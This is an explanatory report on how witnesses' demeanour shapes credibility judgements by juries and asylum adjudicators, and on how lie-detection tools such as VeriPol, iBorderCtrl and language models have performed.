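A defendant's manner can also affect the verdict. Ronald Cotton spent more than ten years in prison for rapes in North Carolina before DNA evidence cleared him. Chalmers and colleagues recount that jurors later said his facial expressions had influenced them. In *The Myth of the Appropriate Response to Trauma*, Leone considers how investigators and jurors treat an "abnormal" reaction to a death or an injury as evidence of guilt, and argues that courts should generally not admit evidence of a defendant's demeanour. There is less evidence that emotion helps a defendant. In an honours thesis at the University of Adelaide, Mihic (2021)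 reports that mock jurors found a woman accused of murder more credible when she was emotional.

### Inside the jury room

Most of these experiments ask people to rate a witness on their own, whereas jurors have to persuade each other. Chalmers and colleagues recorded mock juries deliberating. They filmed two mock trials, each about an hour long, in the High Court in Edinburgh, with actors as the witnesses and a real judge giving the legal directions. Then 863 members of the public took the juror's affirmation, watched one of the films and deliberated for up to 90 minutes in 64 juries of 12 or 15. Half the juries saw a woman accuse a former partner of rape, and the rest saw a man say that an acquaintance had stabbed him outside a bar.

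The table gives the number of juries, out of 32 for each trial, in which anyone used a given point to judge a witness's credibility.

| What jurors discussed | Rape trial | Assault trial |
|---|---|---|
| Match with other evidence | 31 | 19 |
| Motive to lie | 27 | 29 |
| Body language | 25 | 23 |
| Level of emotion | 24 | 3 |
| Amount of detail | 21 | 18 |
| Nervousness | 12 | 15 |

Juries in both trials discussed body language, but they discussed emotion almost only in the rape trial. The man who had been stabbed showed little emotion when he testified, and hardly anyone remarked on it. Jurors expected a woman who had been raped to be visibly affected, but apparently did not expect this of a man who had been stabbed.

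Jurors also disagreed about what they had seen. The actress became upset several times, and at one point a lawyer had to ask whether she could go on. Some jurors thought that nobody could fake such feelings. One said she "didn't come across distressed enough", another expected more "anger and rage", and others suspected that she was a good actress. They disagreed about the accused too. His calm made some doubt him, while others took his apparent anger at the accusation as a sign that he was innocent. Every jury watched the same film, so these disagreements came from the jurors rather than from differences in the witnesses' behaviour.

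Jurors treated the content of her evidence in much the same way. Her account matched her bruises, which is normally a good reason to believe someone, but a few jurors thought she might have made up a story to fit them. Others said that a traumatised woman would have been vaguer. Nobody in the assault juries suggested that the stabbed man had made up his story to match his wound.

The study cannot show how far emotion changed verdicts, because the researchers were studying other features of Scottish juries and filmed only one version of the woman's evidence. An earlier experiment by Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro (2009) varied the complainant's manner in a short trial that actors performed live. Jurors were often puzzled when she was calm and called her cold or calculating, but most found her more credible when she gave exactly the same account in distress.

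### Telling jurors what trauma looks like

Judges sometimes encourage jurors to assess witnesses by their demeanour. The standard Scottish directions, which the judge in the Edinburgh films followed, tell jurors that they may consider witnesses' body language. Guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests warning jurors not to take so many notes that they fail to observe a witness's manner. Chalmers and colleagues want judges to stop recommending demeanour as evidence and to explain why it is unreliable. They doubt that simply telling jurors to ignore demeanour would help, because it might draw their attention to it.

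The first results for such explanations were encouraging. Ellison and Munro gave some mock jurors guidance on the many ways people react to rape. Those jurors mentioned the complainant's demeanour less often, and when someone did raise it, they were more likely to suggest reasons why she might be calm. They were also less likely to say afterwards that more visible distress would have changed their verdict. Ellison's summary of the project, *Complainant credibility and general expert witness testimony in rape trials*, adds that it made little difference whether a judge or an expert witness gave the guidance. According to REF's *Informing Judicial Challenge to Jurors' Stereotypes in Rape Trials*, an account written for Britain's assessment of university research, the work later influenced the directions judges give in England and Wales. Guidance on why a victim might freeze instead of fighting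 back worked less well.

Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman (2022) ran a larger and stricter test, a preregistered online experiment with about 730 participants. Those who read a judge's instruction on how trauma can affect a witness's testimony rated the complainant as less credible than those who did not, however much emotion she showed. The researchers suspect that the instruction left people unsure how to judge credibility at all, so they fell back on general doubt.

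A useful instruction has to narrow the credibility gap between distressed and calm witnesses without making jurors doubt everyone. Suppose that, with no instruction, jurors rate a distressed woman's credibility at 70 out of 100 and a calm woman's at 60. A good instruction might bring both to 65. An instruction that lowered both ratings by 8 points would leave the same gap and make the calm woman worse off. Anyone who tests only whether people rely less on demeanour would miss this harm.

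The 2022 experiment is a limited guide to courtrooms because participants read the case online and did not deliberate. Chalmers and colleagues also note that the published paper omits the wording of the instruction, so readers cannot tell whether a better one would have worked. Other evidence is sparse. Hudspith, Wager and colleagues searched twelve databases for *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* and had only eight mock-juror studies to review. Mihic also found that an instruction about trauma did not change jurors' judgements of guilt. On this evidence, an agency that gives its officers a paragraph about trauma cannot assume that it will help claimants, and should check that it does not make officers more suspicious of all of them.

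### From mock trials to real cases

Nobody can run a real trial twice, with a calm witness and then a tearful one, so the size of the effect in real cases is unknown. Some lawyers think we can learn little about it from mock trials. Cheryl Thomas, who has studied real juries in Britain, argues that jurors who have to serve differ fundamentally from people who volunteer for research. Real jurors also hear evidence for days, know more about a witness's motives and have to live with the verdict. These differences could make them rely less on impressions. Chalmers and colleagues reply that their volunteers were all eligible for jury service, argued heatedly and sometimes forgot that the witnesses were actors.

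Interviews with real jurors give some support to the more hopeful view. Warren Young and colleagues (1999) interviewed 575 jurors from 48 criminal trials in New Zealand. A minority rejected the prosecution's case because of discrepancies in a complainant's evidence, but jurors generally judged credibility carefully and based on the content of testimony. Such interviews probably understate the influence of emotion, since jurors may not notice it or may be reluctant to admit it.

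Real courts do pay attention to emotion. In 2007 a Swedish appeal court heard the case of a 19-year-old woman who had phoned the emergency services shortly after, by her account, two men had drugged and raped her. She was sobbing so much that she could hardly say where she was, and the call became key evidence. There is more reason to rely on such a call than on tears at trial, because she had little time to rehearse and the call recorded her condition soon after the event. But another woman might have made the same call in a flat voice, and the court would then have had no comparable evidence in her favour.

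Johansen (2024), in *Incredibly emotional*, studied how professionals talk about emotion in Danish criminal courts, where a career judge usually sits with two lay judges. She drew on observations of 63 cases of violence and interviews with 102 judges, prosecutors and lawyers. The professionals favoured victims who were "calm and quiet", which they regarded as the Danish way to behave and often contrasted with how people from ethnic minorities express emotion. Prosecutors sometimes tried to explain a minority victim's feelings to the judges, who might otherwise find them incomprehensible.

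The Danish professionals preferred composure, while the mock jurors in the experiments preferred distress. Both results fit expectancy violation, in which people compare a witness with a standard that depends on the crime, the country and who the witness is. Johansen did not measure whether these impressions changed verdicts. She notes that the Danish Institute for Human Rights found that the accused is acquitted more often when the victim is from an ethnic minority, but many things besides demeanour could explain that difference.

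On average, only 9% of rape allegations in Australia, the United States and Europe go to trial, according to the University of Queensland, so police and prosecutors make most of the decisions. They don't have eleven fellow jurors to disagree with them, so their position is closer to that of a mock-trial participant who rates a video alone. Mock trials may therefore be better evidence of how an officer reviewing a file decides than of how a jury does.

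Such mistakes are also hard to correct. In Judicature's *The Changing Science on Memory and Demeanor*, a US trial judge writes that credibility findings are nearly impossible to overturn on appeal, and that courts have done "virtually nothing" about the problem except where eyewitnesses identify suspects. Jurors in many countries deliberate in secret and give no reasons, so a witness who lost because she seemed too calm may have nothing on record to appeal against.

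## How has demeanour counted against people seeking asylum?

Unlike jurors, officials who refuse asylum usually have to write down their reasons, so asylum files record why a decision-maker disbelieved a claimant. Officials do cite demeanour, though far less often than contradictions, and courts disagree about whether they should rely on it at all.

### Why so much rests on the claimant's word

Someone who fled torture often has only her own account as evidence, because the state responsible is most unlikely to admit it, as Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner (2010) point out in *What Assumptions about Human Behaviour Underlie Asylum Judgments?* She may also have left without her papers, and people who threaten dissidents seldom do it in writing. In the United States, a claimant's testimony can be enough by itself, but only if it is credible, persuasive and specific. An appeals court set out that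 rule in the case of Li, a Chinese claimant (judgment reproduced by FindLaw). A claimant with no other evidence will usually lose her case if she is found not credible.

*Investigating deception findings in Canadian refugee status rejections* (Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie, 2025) cites a study of 303 Canadian refusals in which adjudicators found some deception in 85% and refused 72% on credibility alone. Judges also often overturn first decisions. In 2008 the UK Home Office refused 13,505 applications, and judges allowed 2,475 of the 10,720 appeals they heard. Some of those appeals succeeded because conditions in the claimant's country had changed, but others probably corrected a mistake.

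Most claimants speak through an interpreter, so the officer sees a claimant's expressions a few seconds before hearing what she said. If she sobs, she may have moved on by the time the officer learns which sentence the sob came with. A long pause may come from the interpreter searching for a word. Trauma also makes demeanour harder to read, since it can leave people numb or agitated. In a doctoral thesis, *Perceived Credibility in an Asylum-Seeking Context*, Bailey (2023) cites estimates that about 31% of refugees and asylum seekers have PTSD.

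### What the rules allow

American law is the most explicit about using demeanour. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, an immigration judge may base a credibility finding on a claimant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness". The judge may also count any inconsistency, even one that does not go to the heart of the claim, as an appeals court noted in *Zou v. Garland*. The Act creates no presumption that a claimant is telling the truth. Willamette Law Online's *Dong v. Garland* (2022) summarises a typical dispute, in which a man who claimed religious persecution challenged an immigration judge's finding that he was not credible.

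Canadian adjudicators start from the opposite presumption. Since *Maldonado*, a 1980 judgment of the Federal Court of Appeal, they have had to treat a claimant's sworn testimony as true unless they have a reason to doubt it. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides claims, tells its members that they may consider a witness's manner but should be very cautious about it. Canadian judges often cite *Faryna v. Chorny* (1952), a civil case in which the court held that demeanour alone cannot settle credibility. The court said the better test was whether the story fits what an informed person would find probable in that place and those conditions.

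According to Bailey, British officials following Home Office guidance assess whether an account is detailed, specific, consistent, coherent and plausible. These criteria do not mention demeanour. Parliament has told officials to count some conduct against claimants, such as failing to seek asylum in the first safe country they reached, but that rule concerns what people did on their journey rather than how they look in an interview.

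In *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), the Court of Appeal in England gave one of the firmest judicial warnings against relying on demeanour. The claimant's lawyers had argued that the tribunal judge took so long to write the decision that the judge's memory of the evidence must have faded. Lord Justice Leggatt replied that drawing conclusions about truthfulness from demeanour is "usually unreliable and often dangerous". He accepted that judges cannot wholly ignore the impression a witness makes, but wrote that they risk acting on bias if they give it significant weight. He said they should instead compare what the witness said with the other evidence and the known facts.

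*Beyond Proof* (2013), UNHCR's study of how European countries assess credibility, similarly treats demeanour as an unreliable sign. According to Bailey's summary, this is because officers interpret it through their own values, prejudices and experiences. The EU's asylum agency likewise directs case officers to the detail, consistency and plausibility of the account. In 2013 the International Association of Refugee Law Judges advised its members to avoid relying on demeanour in virtually all situations, and to give sustainable reasons if they did. EU law still leaves room for demeanour, because where a claimant has no documents, officials must also be satisfied of her "general credibility", a phrase broad enough to include an officer's impression of her.

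### Demeanour in real decisions

In the American case *Singh-Kaur v. INS* (1999), an immigration judge disbelieved an Indian man who, the judge wrote, had begun to "literally jump around in his seat" under cross-examination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the refusal and gave special deference to the observation, which it could not check. The man's account had other problems too, but a frightened man telling the truth would also be expected to squirm under hostile questions.

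A British judge drew the opposite inference from a calm manner. In one of the decisions that Herlihy and colleagues collected, the judge allowed an appeal partly because the man answered "in a very measured way" and did not seem to be exaggerating. Composure also helped victims in the Danish courts. By the judge's reasoning, a claimant who wept through her answers might have seemed to be embellishing, but the mock jurors who wanted more distress from a rape complainant would have favoured her over the calm man.

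Judges have also treated demeanour as evidence of sexual orientation. Another British judge in the collection wrote, after "the opportunity of observing the appellant", that the man's behaviour supported his claim to be gay. In *Todorovic v. U.S. Attorney General* (2010), an American immigration judge concluded from a Serbian claimant's demeanour that he "does not appear to be overtly gay". The Eleventh Circuit appeals court sent the case back because the judge had relied on a stereotype. The British judge's reasoning was no better, but the claimant had no reason to challenge it because it favoured him.

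Descriptions of demeanour are often too vague to test. In *Jibril v. Gonzales*, the Ninth Circuit reviewed an immigration judge's doubts about a Somali man, which rested partly on his "evasive and unresponsive demeanor". A recording could show a pause, a glance away or an answer to a different question, but "evasive" is a conclusion about his motives. In *Paramasamy v. Ashcroft* (2002), the same court had rejected what it called "cookie cutter" findings about a Sri Lankan woman, because the immigration judge had used standard wording that also appeared in other claimants' cases. In *Shrestha v. Holder* (2010), its main ruling on the REAL ID Act's credibility rules, the court held that a judge who finds a claimant unresponsive must identify particular moments in the record. Even with that requirement, a judge can describe a claimant's fidgeting accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion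 from it.

### How often officials write it down

British immigration judges have said they rely on "common sense and experience", according to Herlihy and Turner. To see what this meant in practice, Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner studied 30 appeal decisions from 2001 to 2007, obtained through two law firms. They marked every passage that depended on an assumption about how people behave, and found 117 in the last ten decisions alone. Most concerned what a person in danger would have done, how officials in other countries act, or how a truthful story holds together. One judge expected a woman to remember exactly when she was raped. Only one decision, about a gay man, plainly relied on demeanour.

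The judges also contradicted one another. One found it implausible that a fleeing family had packed its documents in the car in advance, while another accepted a story that did "stretch the imagination". In an earlier survey, Jarvis, a senior immigration judge, asked 44 colleagues in London to rate 27 factors for their importance to credibility, and also found little consistency in several areas, including demeanour.

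Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie examined a larger set, 120 refusals that Canadian adjudicators issued in 2019. Adjudicators had accused the claimant of deception in nearly three-quarters of them. Graduate students in psychology then looked for the assumptions about human behaviour behind the accusations in 89 decisions. In 33 of these (37%), the reasoning depended on an assumption about demeanour. These assumptions concerned manner of speech in 26 decisions, appearance or behaviour at the hearing in 13, and the expression of emotion in only four.

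Refugee lawyers on the team separately judged how strongly each ground supported the refusal. Adjudicators cited the manner or general quality of the testimony, which included vagueness and lack of detail as well as hesitation, in 25 decisions. It made a significant difference in 18 and would have been enough by itself in two. They cited contradictions in 78 decisions, and these would have been enough in 32. This seems consistent with *Adjudicating Credibility*, a study of mental health assessments in American immigration cases that surveyed clinicians and lawyers. The clinicians thought that adjudicators cared most about consistency and plausibility, and least about whether an account fitted what psychologists know of trauma.

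Canadian adjudicators, then, hardly ever give showing the wrong emotion as a written reason for refusing someone. But Evans Cameron and colleagues, who studied these written reasons, warn that an adjudicator could reach a conclusion on one ground and defend it on another. An adjudicator who doubts a claimant because she did not cry has good reason to write about her conflicting dates instead, since a court is much less likely to object to that. Most of the Edinburgh rape juries, which did not have to defend their reasons to anyone outside the room, openly discussed the complainant's emotion. The four Canadian decisions are therefore best read as a minimum.

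Interviews give some evidence of what written reasons may omit. The National Communication Association's *The Role of Nonverbal Behavior in Asylum Interviews and Hearings*, which describes research by a scholar named Bishop, quotes a former American immigration judge who said that observations of demeanour should usually not affect the outcome, but that "for some judges, they're very important". Bishop found that both judges and asylum seekers associate eye contact with credibility. One claimant had concentrated on keeping eye contact with the officer throughout the interview. Officers who treat eye contact as a sign of credibility may therefore favour claimants who have heard that it matters.

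### One interview, acted several ways

Researchers cannot tell from real case files what would have happened if the same person had behaved differently, so psychologists have used actors. For *The importance of looking credible*, Rogers, Fox and Herlihy (2014) filmed one man in four versions of an asylum interview based on a torture survivor's published story. In one version he showed signs of PTSD, such as startling at a noise and staring into space. In another he showed behaviour that research links with lying, in a third he showed both, and in the last he showed neither. Each of 118 British students watched one version and rated the man and his story from 1 (most credible) to 10 (least).

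| Version of the interview | Average rating (lower is more credible) |
|---|---|
| Signs of PTSD only | 4.51 |
| Signs of lying only | 5.52 |
| Neither | 5.56 |
| Signs of PTSD and of lying | 6.38 |

The researchers had expected signs of trauma to make the man less believable, because people often mistake them for signs of lying. Instead, he scored best when he showed only signs of trauma, and worst when he showed signs of both trauma and lying. The gap between these two versions, about one standard deviation, was the only one large enough to pass the study's strict statistical test. Real claimants may often show both. For example, a trafficked woman may be traumatised by what happened to her and also lying about her journey because her traffickers still threaten her family.

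The students' explanations suggest they interpreted the man's behaviour to fit a judgement they had already made. One who saw him hesitate in the PTSD version wrote that he was "searching for the words", while another who saw similar pauses in the mixed version thought he was "over-thinking it". Many who saw the plain version complained that he was not distressed enough. One sceptic noticed that the man stopped shaking when he stopped talking about the torture, and took this as the main sign that he was lying.

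In a later experiment, *Perceived Credibility of Asylum Claimants* (2025), 128 people acting as asylum officials watched either the PTSD-only or the plain performance. The acted distress did not make them believe the claimant more, according to Bailey's thesis, which appears to describe the same experiment in full. On a scale where 10 was the most credible, the PTSD performance averaged about 7.1 and the plain one 7.0, a difference well within chance. The published summary gives a different impression, reporting higher credibility ratings when a claimant with PTSD showed fear or distress.

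Viewers tended to believe him more when they thought he looked more afraid (a correlation of 0.54), and those who saw little or no emotion in him tended to believe him less. They disagreed about what they were seeing. When he jumped at the sound of a door, one person found it "very believable" and another said that it "seemed fake". Viewers' own compassion correlated even more strongly with belief (0.72), statistically accounting for about half of the variation in the credibility ratings.

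These correlations do not show that feelings produced belief, because a viewer who already believes a story of torture will naturally see fear in the teller and feel sorry for him. One participant described this order, saying they had not been "convinced at an early stage" and so felt nothing. The experiment also cannot rule out an effect of acted distress, since a study of this size would miss a modest effect about half the time. Half the participants read a one-page description of PTSD before watching, but it made no reliable difference to their ratings, another poor result for written briefings.

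Appearance alone may matter less than feared. In an experiment described in Åbo Akademi University's *An Experimental Test of Stereotype Congruency in Credibility Assessments*, 383 people read a realistic file on a gay or lesbian claimant, with a photograph that researchers had altered to fit stereotypes or not. The photograph did not affect credibility. The best predictor of belief was whether readers thought the claimant had a good moral character, and readers were less inclined to believe claimants who seemed competent. The paper suggests that capable people may look more able to deceive, and that a more obvious stereotype might have had an effect.

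All three experiments mainly tested people who do not decide asylum claims. Rogers, Fox and Herlihy mention a 2006 study in which a complainant's emotion did not sway professional judges, but the later pooled research on rape complainants found no reliable difference between professionals and the public. Asylum officials also hear many accounts of torture, which could make them more careful or less easily moved by them.

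### The case for watching the claimant

The best argument for considering demeanour is that a written record can mislead. In *Zhou Yun Zhang v. INS* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York said that a judge in the room can often see at once whether a claimant misunderstood a badly worded question, and can tell whether someone who hesitates is trying to remember or struggling with a script. Hearings also protect claimants. In *Singh* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada faulted a system that let officials refuse people without hearing them in person. Justice Bertha Wilson wrote that fundamental justice requires an oral hearing when credibility is seriously in question.

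Judges who accept this argument tend to defer to whoever saw the witness. One American court said in 1985 that an immigration judge is uniquely qualified to decide whether testimony has the "ring of truth". Under the standard quoted in *Zou v. Garland*, the appeals court must accept a credibility finding unless no reasonable judge could have made it. The Supreme Court also required restraint in *Garland v. Ming Dai* (2021), criticising the Ninth Circuit for treating claimants as truthful whenever an immigration judge had not explicitly found against their credibility.

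Supporters add that nobody proposes to refuse a claim on demeanour alone. The REAL ID Act requires judges to consider all the circumstances, and the Canadian figures suggest that demeanour is rarely the only reason for a refusal. There is also a case for letting judges mention demeanour, because if the law forbade it, some would still rely on it without leaving a record that could support an appeal. The claimant in *Todorovic* won his appeal because the judge had written down what he inferred from the man's manner.

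The points about misunderstood questions and candour are sound, but noticing that a claimant has not understood a question is different from noticing that she is lying. The students who watched the actor could not agree on whether a pause came from memory or invention, and people in the lie-detection research who watched a speaker did hardly better than guessing. Wilson herself later criticised the belief that judges and juries are "thoroughly knowledgeable" about human nature, in a passage that Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner quote. She wanted claimants to be heard, and decision-makers can do that without reading their faces.

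Demeanour is even harder to read across cultures. In *Iao v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner listed failings that his court kept finding in immigration judges' decisions. They included too little awareness of how interpreters cause misunderstandings, and of how hard it is to judge credibility from the demeanour of someone from a remote culture.

An appeals court can compare two dates in a transcript, but it cannot see whether a witness squirmed, or why, so it defers most to the original decision-maker on demeanour. If watching a witness adds little information, these findings rest on the weakest evidence and most need checking, yet the claimant has the least material with which to challenge them.

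Treating demeanour as only one factor offers little protection, because it can change the weight an officer gives the others. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman is telling the truth, and she then gives two different dates for her brother's arrest. If such a slip appears in 40% of true accounts and 60% of false ones, the officer's belief in her should fall to 40%. But she has also avoided the officer's eyes, and the officer now thinks that only 15% of honest people would make such a slip, so the officer's belief in her falls to 20%. The officer will mention the dates in the written decision, but an appeal judge reading it will not be able to tell that her lack of eye contact affected the outcome.

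Officers can still defensibly use demeanour as a reason to ask a question. If a claimant looks away or falls silent, an officer can check that the claimant understood, offer a break or rephrase the question, and then assess the answer. Under this approach, claimants do not have to explain why they are calm, and those who fidget get another chance to speak.

### On a screen

Video hearings weaken the case for deference further. In *Rusu v. INS* (2002), a Romanian man testified by video link. He was missing teeth, which he said was the result of torture, and the judge had trouble understanding him. A federal appeals court acknowledged that video can make credibility and demeanour harder to judge, and criticised how the hearing was conducted. It still upheld the refusal because he had not shown that a better hearing would have changed the result.

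It is unclear whether video hearings change outcomes. Frank and Edward Walsh (2008) compared American asylum cases from the mid-2000s and found that judges granted claims about half as often by video as in person. But the groups also differed in other ways, since many people who appear by video are detained and have no lawyer. Ingrid Eagly (2015) compared detained immigrants with one another and found that judges did not refuse claims more often by video. Instead, people on video were less likely to find a lawyer or apply to stay. This suggests a harm that has little to do with how they looked. In experiments, though, observers have believed the same witness less on video than in person. American appeals courts apply the same deferential standard to a credibility finding whether the judge saw the claimant in person or by video.

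## How have lie detectors and emotion-reading software performed on claimants?

Software for judging whether claimants are honest has done poorly wherever outsiders have checked it, and often nobody has checked. British councils ran benefit callers' voices through a lie detector, an EU project scored travellers' faces, and the Spanish police used a program to pick out false robbery reports. An American insurer said it could find signs of fraud in claim videos, then retracted the statement two days later. All four episodes are over. The Spanish program had the best evidence behind it, and its history best shows how a program can score above 90% and still be a poor guide to who is lying.

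### Voices on the benefits line

Voice risk analysis looks for changes in a caller's voice that supposedly go with lying. British councils began trying it in 2007 on people claiming Housing Benefit and Council Tax Benefit, which helped people on low incomes with their rent and local tax. According to ITPro's *Lie detectors to combat benefit fraud*, the software flagged suspect calls for follow-up, and operators were trained in questioning techniques and behavioural analysis. The Department for Work and Pensions called the early results from seven pilots covering 14 councils positive and offered £1.5 million for 15 more projects. A larger trial ran from late 2008 through 2009.

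This set-up made the software hard to evaluate. If a council caught more fraud, the reason might have been the software or the operator's questions. Some callers might also have dropped their claims when told that a lie detector was in use. The council would record a saving each time, whether the caller was dishonest or was honest but afraid of the machine.

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) reports the views of staff, claimants and potential claimants in Aberdeen, Barking and Dagenham, Coventry and Doncaster. These interviews can establish how people felt about the calls, but not whether the software flagged the right ones. In reply to a freedom of information request, DWP (2011) said it could not conclude that the technology "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment" and had decided not to use it.

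That failure to find a benefit does not prove the software was useless, but there was never much reason to expect it to work. Liars seem slightly more tense than honest speakers on average, but the difference is too small to show who is lying, and someone calling about unpaid rent could sound strained for many other reasons.

### Faces at the border

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that planned to question travellers before they set out. A traveller would log on at home, upload an image of their passport and answer questions from an animated border guard, a brown-haired man in a navy uniform. Software called Silent Talker tracked tiny movements of the traveller's face through the webcam, and a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, used them to estimate whether the answers were deceptive. The project combined this with identity checks, document checks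 and a risk assessment, according to AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making.

The developers tested the prototype on 32 volunteers, some of whom lied on instruction, and reported that it was right about three times in four. With so few people, a program that judges 24 of 32 correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 87%. According to The Intercept (2019), the researchers acknowledged that men outnumbered women among the volunteers, and that white Europeans outnumbered people of Asian or Arabic background. The head of the EU's data protection watchdog at the time, Giovanni Buttarelli, told the outlet he was concerned that the system might discriminate by ethnic origin.

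Even if the 75% figure were exact, the software would be of little use at a border. If 10,000 travellers took the test and 100 were lying, it would catch 75 of the liars and flag 2,475 honest people, so 97% of those flagged would be telling the truth. The volunteers who lied were also acting and had nothing to lose, whereas an honest traveller with a visa problem may be very frightened.

In 2018 the project moved on to trials in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, led by Hungary's national police. TheBlaze's *AI 'lie detector' test to scrutinize travelers' faces* (2018) quotes the coordinator defending it as a mixture of "existing and proven technologies" and novel ones that would help border guards. The passport and fingerprint checks are proven, but the lie detector is not. Statewatch's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* reports that the system wrongly flagged an honest answer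 when The Intercept tried it. A single mistake proves little, since a tool with 75% accuracy would make many.

The project ended in 2019 and never became a routine border check. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked the EU's research funding agency for its documents on the project, including those on ethics, and sued when it withheld many of them. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour but let the agency withhold material the court accepted as commercially sensitive. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023, so the public could not read all of the reasoning behind a publicly funded test of travellers' honesty.

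### VeriPol and the robbery reports

VeriPol used only the wording of a robbery report to estimate the probability that it was false. Its developers, who included an officer in Spain's interior ministry, described it in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018). They started with 1,122 reports from 2015, 588 labelled false and 534 labelled true. The program counted the words and grammatical forms in each report, dropped words too rare to be reliable, and weighted the remaining features using logistic regression, the method DWP uses to find urgent journal messages.

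In VeriPol's model, the word "lawyer" raised a report's odds of being false by about half, while mentioning a neighbour lowered them by about a quarter. References to insurance, an iPhone or an attacker in a motorcycle helmet also raised the odds, as did short sentences and phrases like "could not see". Descriptions of a struggle, with words such as "shout" and "grab", lowered them. VeriPol was not built to read emotion, but it would have rated a report as more likely to be false if the victim froze, was robbed from behind and described it in a few flat sentences.

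In the developers' tests, VeriPol classified 91.5% of the reports correctly. It caught 545 of the 588 false ones and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones. Two experienced officers who read 659 of the same reports were right 76% and 73% of the time, against 93% for VeriPol. One officer called most reports false and recognised only 39% of the true ones.

In June 2017 the developers tried VeriPol for a week in Murcia and a week in Málaga. Officers questioned people whose reports it had rated as probably false, and closed a case as false only if the person confessed. About 83% of those questioned confessed. The developers called this a minimum for the tool's precision, because some liars would not have confessed. They also reported a large increase in productivity, although their paper gives the number of cases closed as 64 in the text and 80 in a table. In earlier years the two areas together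 had closed about 15 such cases in all of June.

The comparison with earlier Junes overstates the software's effect. Two specialists in false reports came to each city to supervise, and VeriPol screened every open robbery case from 2017 as well as the new ones. A week of specialist attention to a backlog would probably have raised the numbers without the software. The developers also did not report what happened when officers questioned people whose reports VeriPol had rated as true, so nobody can tell how many of them would have confessed.

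How useful VeriPol could be depended on how many robbery reports were false. Police had proved only 3.98% of Spain's 2015 reports false, but the developers suggested that the real figure might be about 57%, the rate in the police department that was most successful at exposing false reports. Applying the error rates from the developers' tests to these two figures gives very different results for every 1,000 reports.

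| Share of reports that are false | False reports caught | Honest victims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 528 | 42 | 93% |
| 4% | 37 | 93 | 28% |

The 83% confession rate in the pilot is consistent with about a third of the country's robbery reports being false. It could also have occurred if officers questioned people only in the most suspicious cases, or if some honest people confessed.

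Spain's police introduced VeriPol across the country in 2018. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia review coordinated by Martínez Garay (2025), found that nobody had re-evaluated it since. The developers had given the police the tool for free but wanted payment to maintain it, and the two sides had not yet signed a contract when the review closed in late 2022. Police ran 49,702 reports through VeriPol in 2019 and concluded, whether through VeriPol or otherwise, that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. The review points out that either VeriPol is as accurate as its developers say, in which case false reports are rare and the problem it was meant to solve is small, or false reports are as common as the developers supposed and VeriPol was missing most of them.

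The police also hoped that VeriPol would deter false reports, and the number of faked robberies they recorded fell after its launch. But that number had already fallen from 1,685 in 2015 to 1,259 in 2017. A legal change in 2015 had also made it harder to prosecute people for false reports, so officers may have put less effort into identifying them.

By 2022 police were using VeriPol on only a few thousand reports a year. They told the Valencia researchers that they did not want to encourage its use until it was updated. Police stopped using it on 21 October 2024, according to *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), by the Spanish investigative outlet Civio. The interior ministry said the reason was that the tool had no validity in court. It did not concede that VeriPol was inaccurate, and it refused to give Civio figures on how police had used it.

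### Lemonade's claim videos

Lemonade, a New York insurer, asks customers to report some claims by video in its app. In a May 2021 Twitter thread reported by Vice, the company wrote that its software collected up to 1,600 data points from a video of a customer answering 13 questions and could "pick up non-verbal cues that traditional insurers can't". The thread implied that Lemonade could use the videos to detect lying and refuse claims.

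Lemonade deleted the thread after two days of criticism, calling it awful. In a blog post quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2021), the company said that software never rejected claims and that "non-verbal cues" had been a bad choice of words for its use of facial recognition to find people who file claims under several identities. Its finance chief told Claims Journal (2021) that the company had not meant to suggest that it used customers' expressions to detect fraud.

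Comparing faces to see whether two claims come from the same person is a different task from judging honesty from a face, and an investigator can check the answer. If Lemonade's correction is accurate, the company never had an emotion-reading fraud detector, so the episode is evidence about its marketing and not about the accuracy of such software. Customers could not check either the original account or the correction, because the company published no test of what it did with the videos.

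### Can language models tell?

Language models have not so far overcome the limits of older lie detectors. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) collected about 39,000 judgements from language models and found that 54.6% were right, almost the same as the 54% that people manage. The models classed 58.3% of statements as truthful, so on average they leaned towards belief.

How often the models believed statements depended heavily on what the researchers gave them to read. With material on truth-default theory, which holds that people normally presume honesty, the models accepted 88.1% of statements as true. With material on the verifiability approach, which looks for details that someone could check, they accepted only 32.2%. Average accuracy stayed between 50.9% and 58.8% whichever theory they had. An office using such a model could therefore go from believing most claimants to doubting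 most of them by changing a background document, with about the same error rate. A model given the verifiability material would especially disadvantage refugees, who often have no documents and few details that anyone can check.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) also found that language models tended to believe statements when the instructions were simple. Asking smaller models to reason step by step tended to make them more likely to call statements lies. Larger models, including GPT-4o, were more consistent but not notably more accurate. The researchers suspect that models trained to be helpful judge whether a statement is plausible, not whether its writer means to deceive. This tendency could hurt honest claimants too, because a true account of persecution can sound implausible to someone who has never lived under the government responsible.

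GPT-4o is now several generations old, and newer models may do better. But the Home Office uses GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews, so its weaknesses still matter to claimants.

Training a model on labelled examples, called fine-tuning, helps more than giving it instructions. In the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, fine-tuned models beat older statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points, while large language models, which researchers mostly used through instructions alone, did 1.2 points worse than those methods. The gain from training does not always carry over to other kinds of lies. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which a program trained to detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. Programs also performed poorly when lies were rare or very common. If nine in ten statements were true, or nine in ten were lies, the average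 program would score 83.6%, while a program that always gave the more common answer would score 90%.

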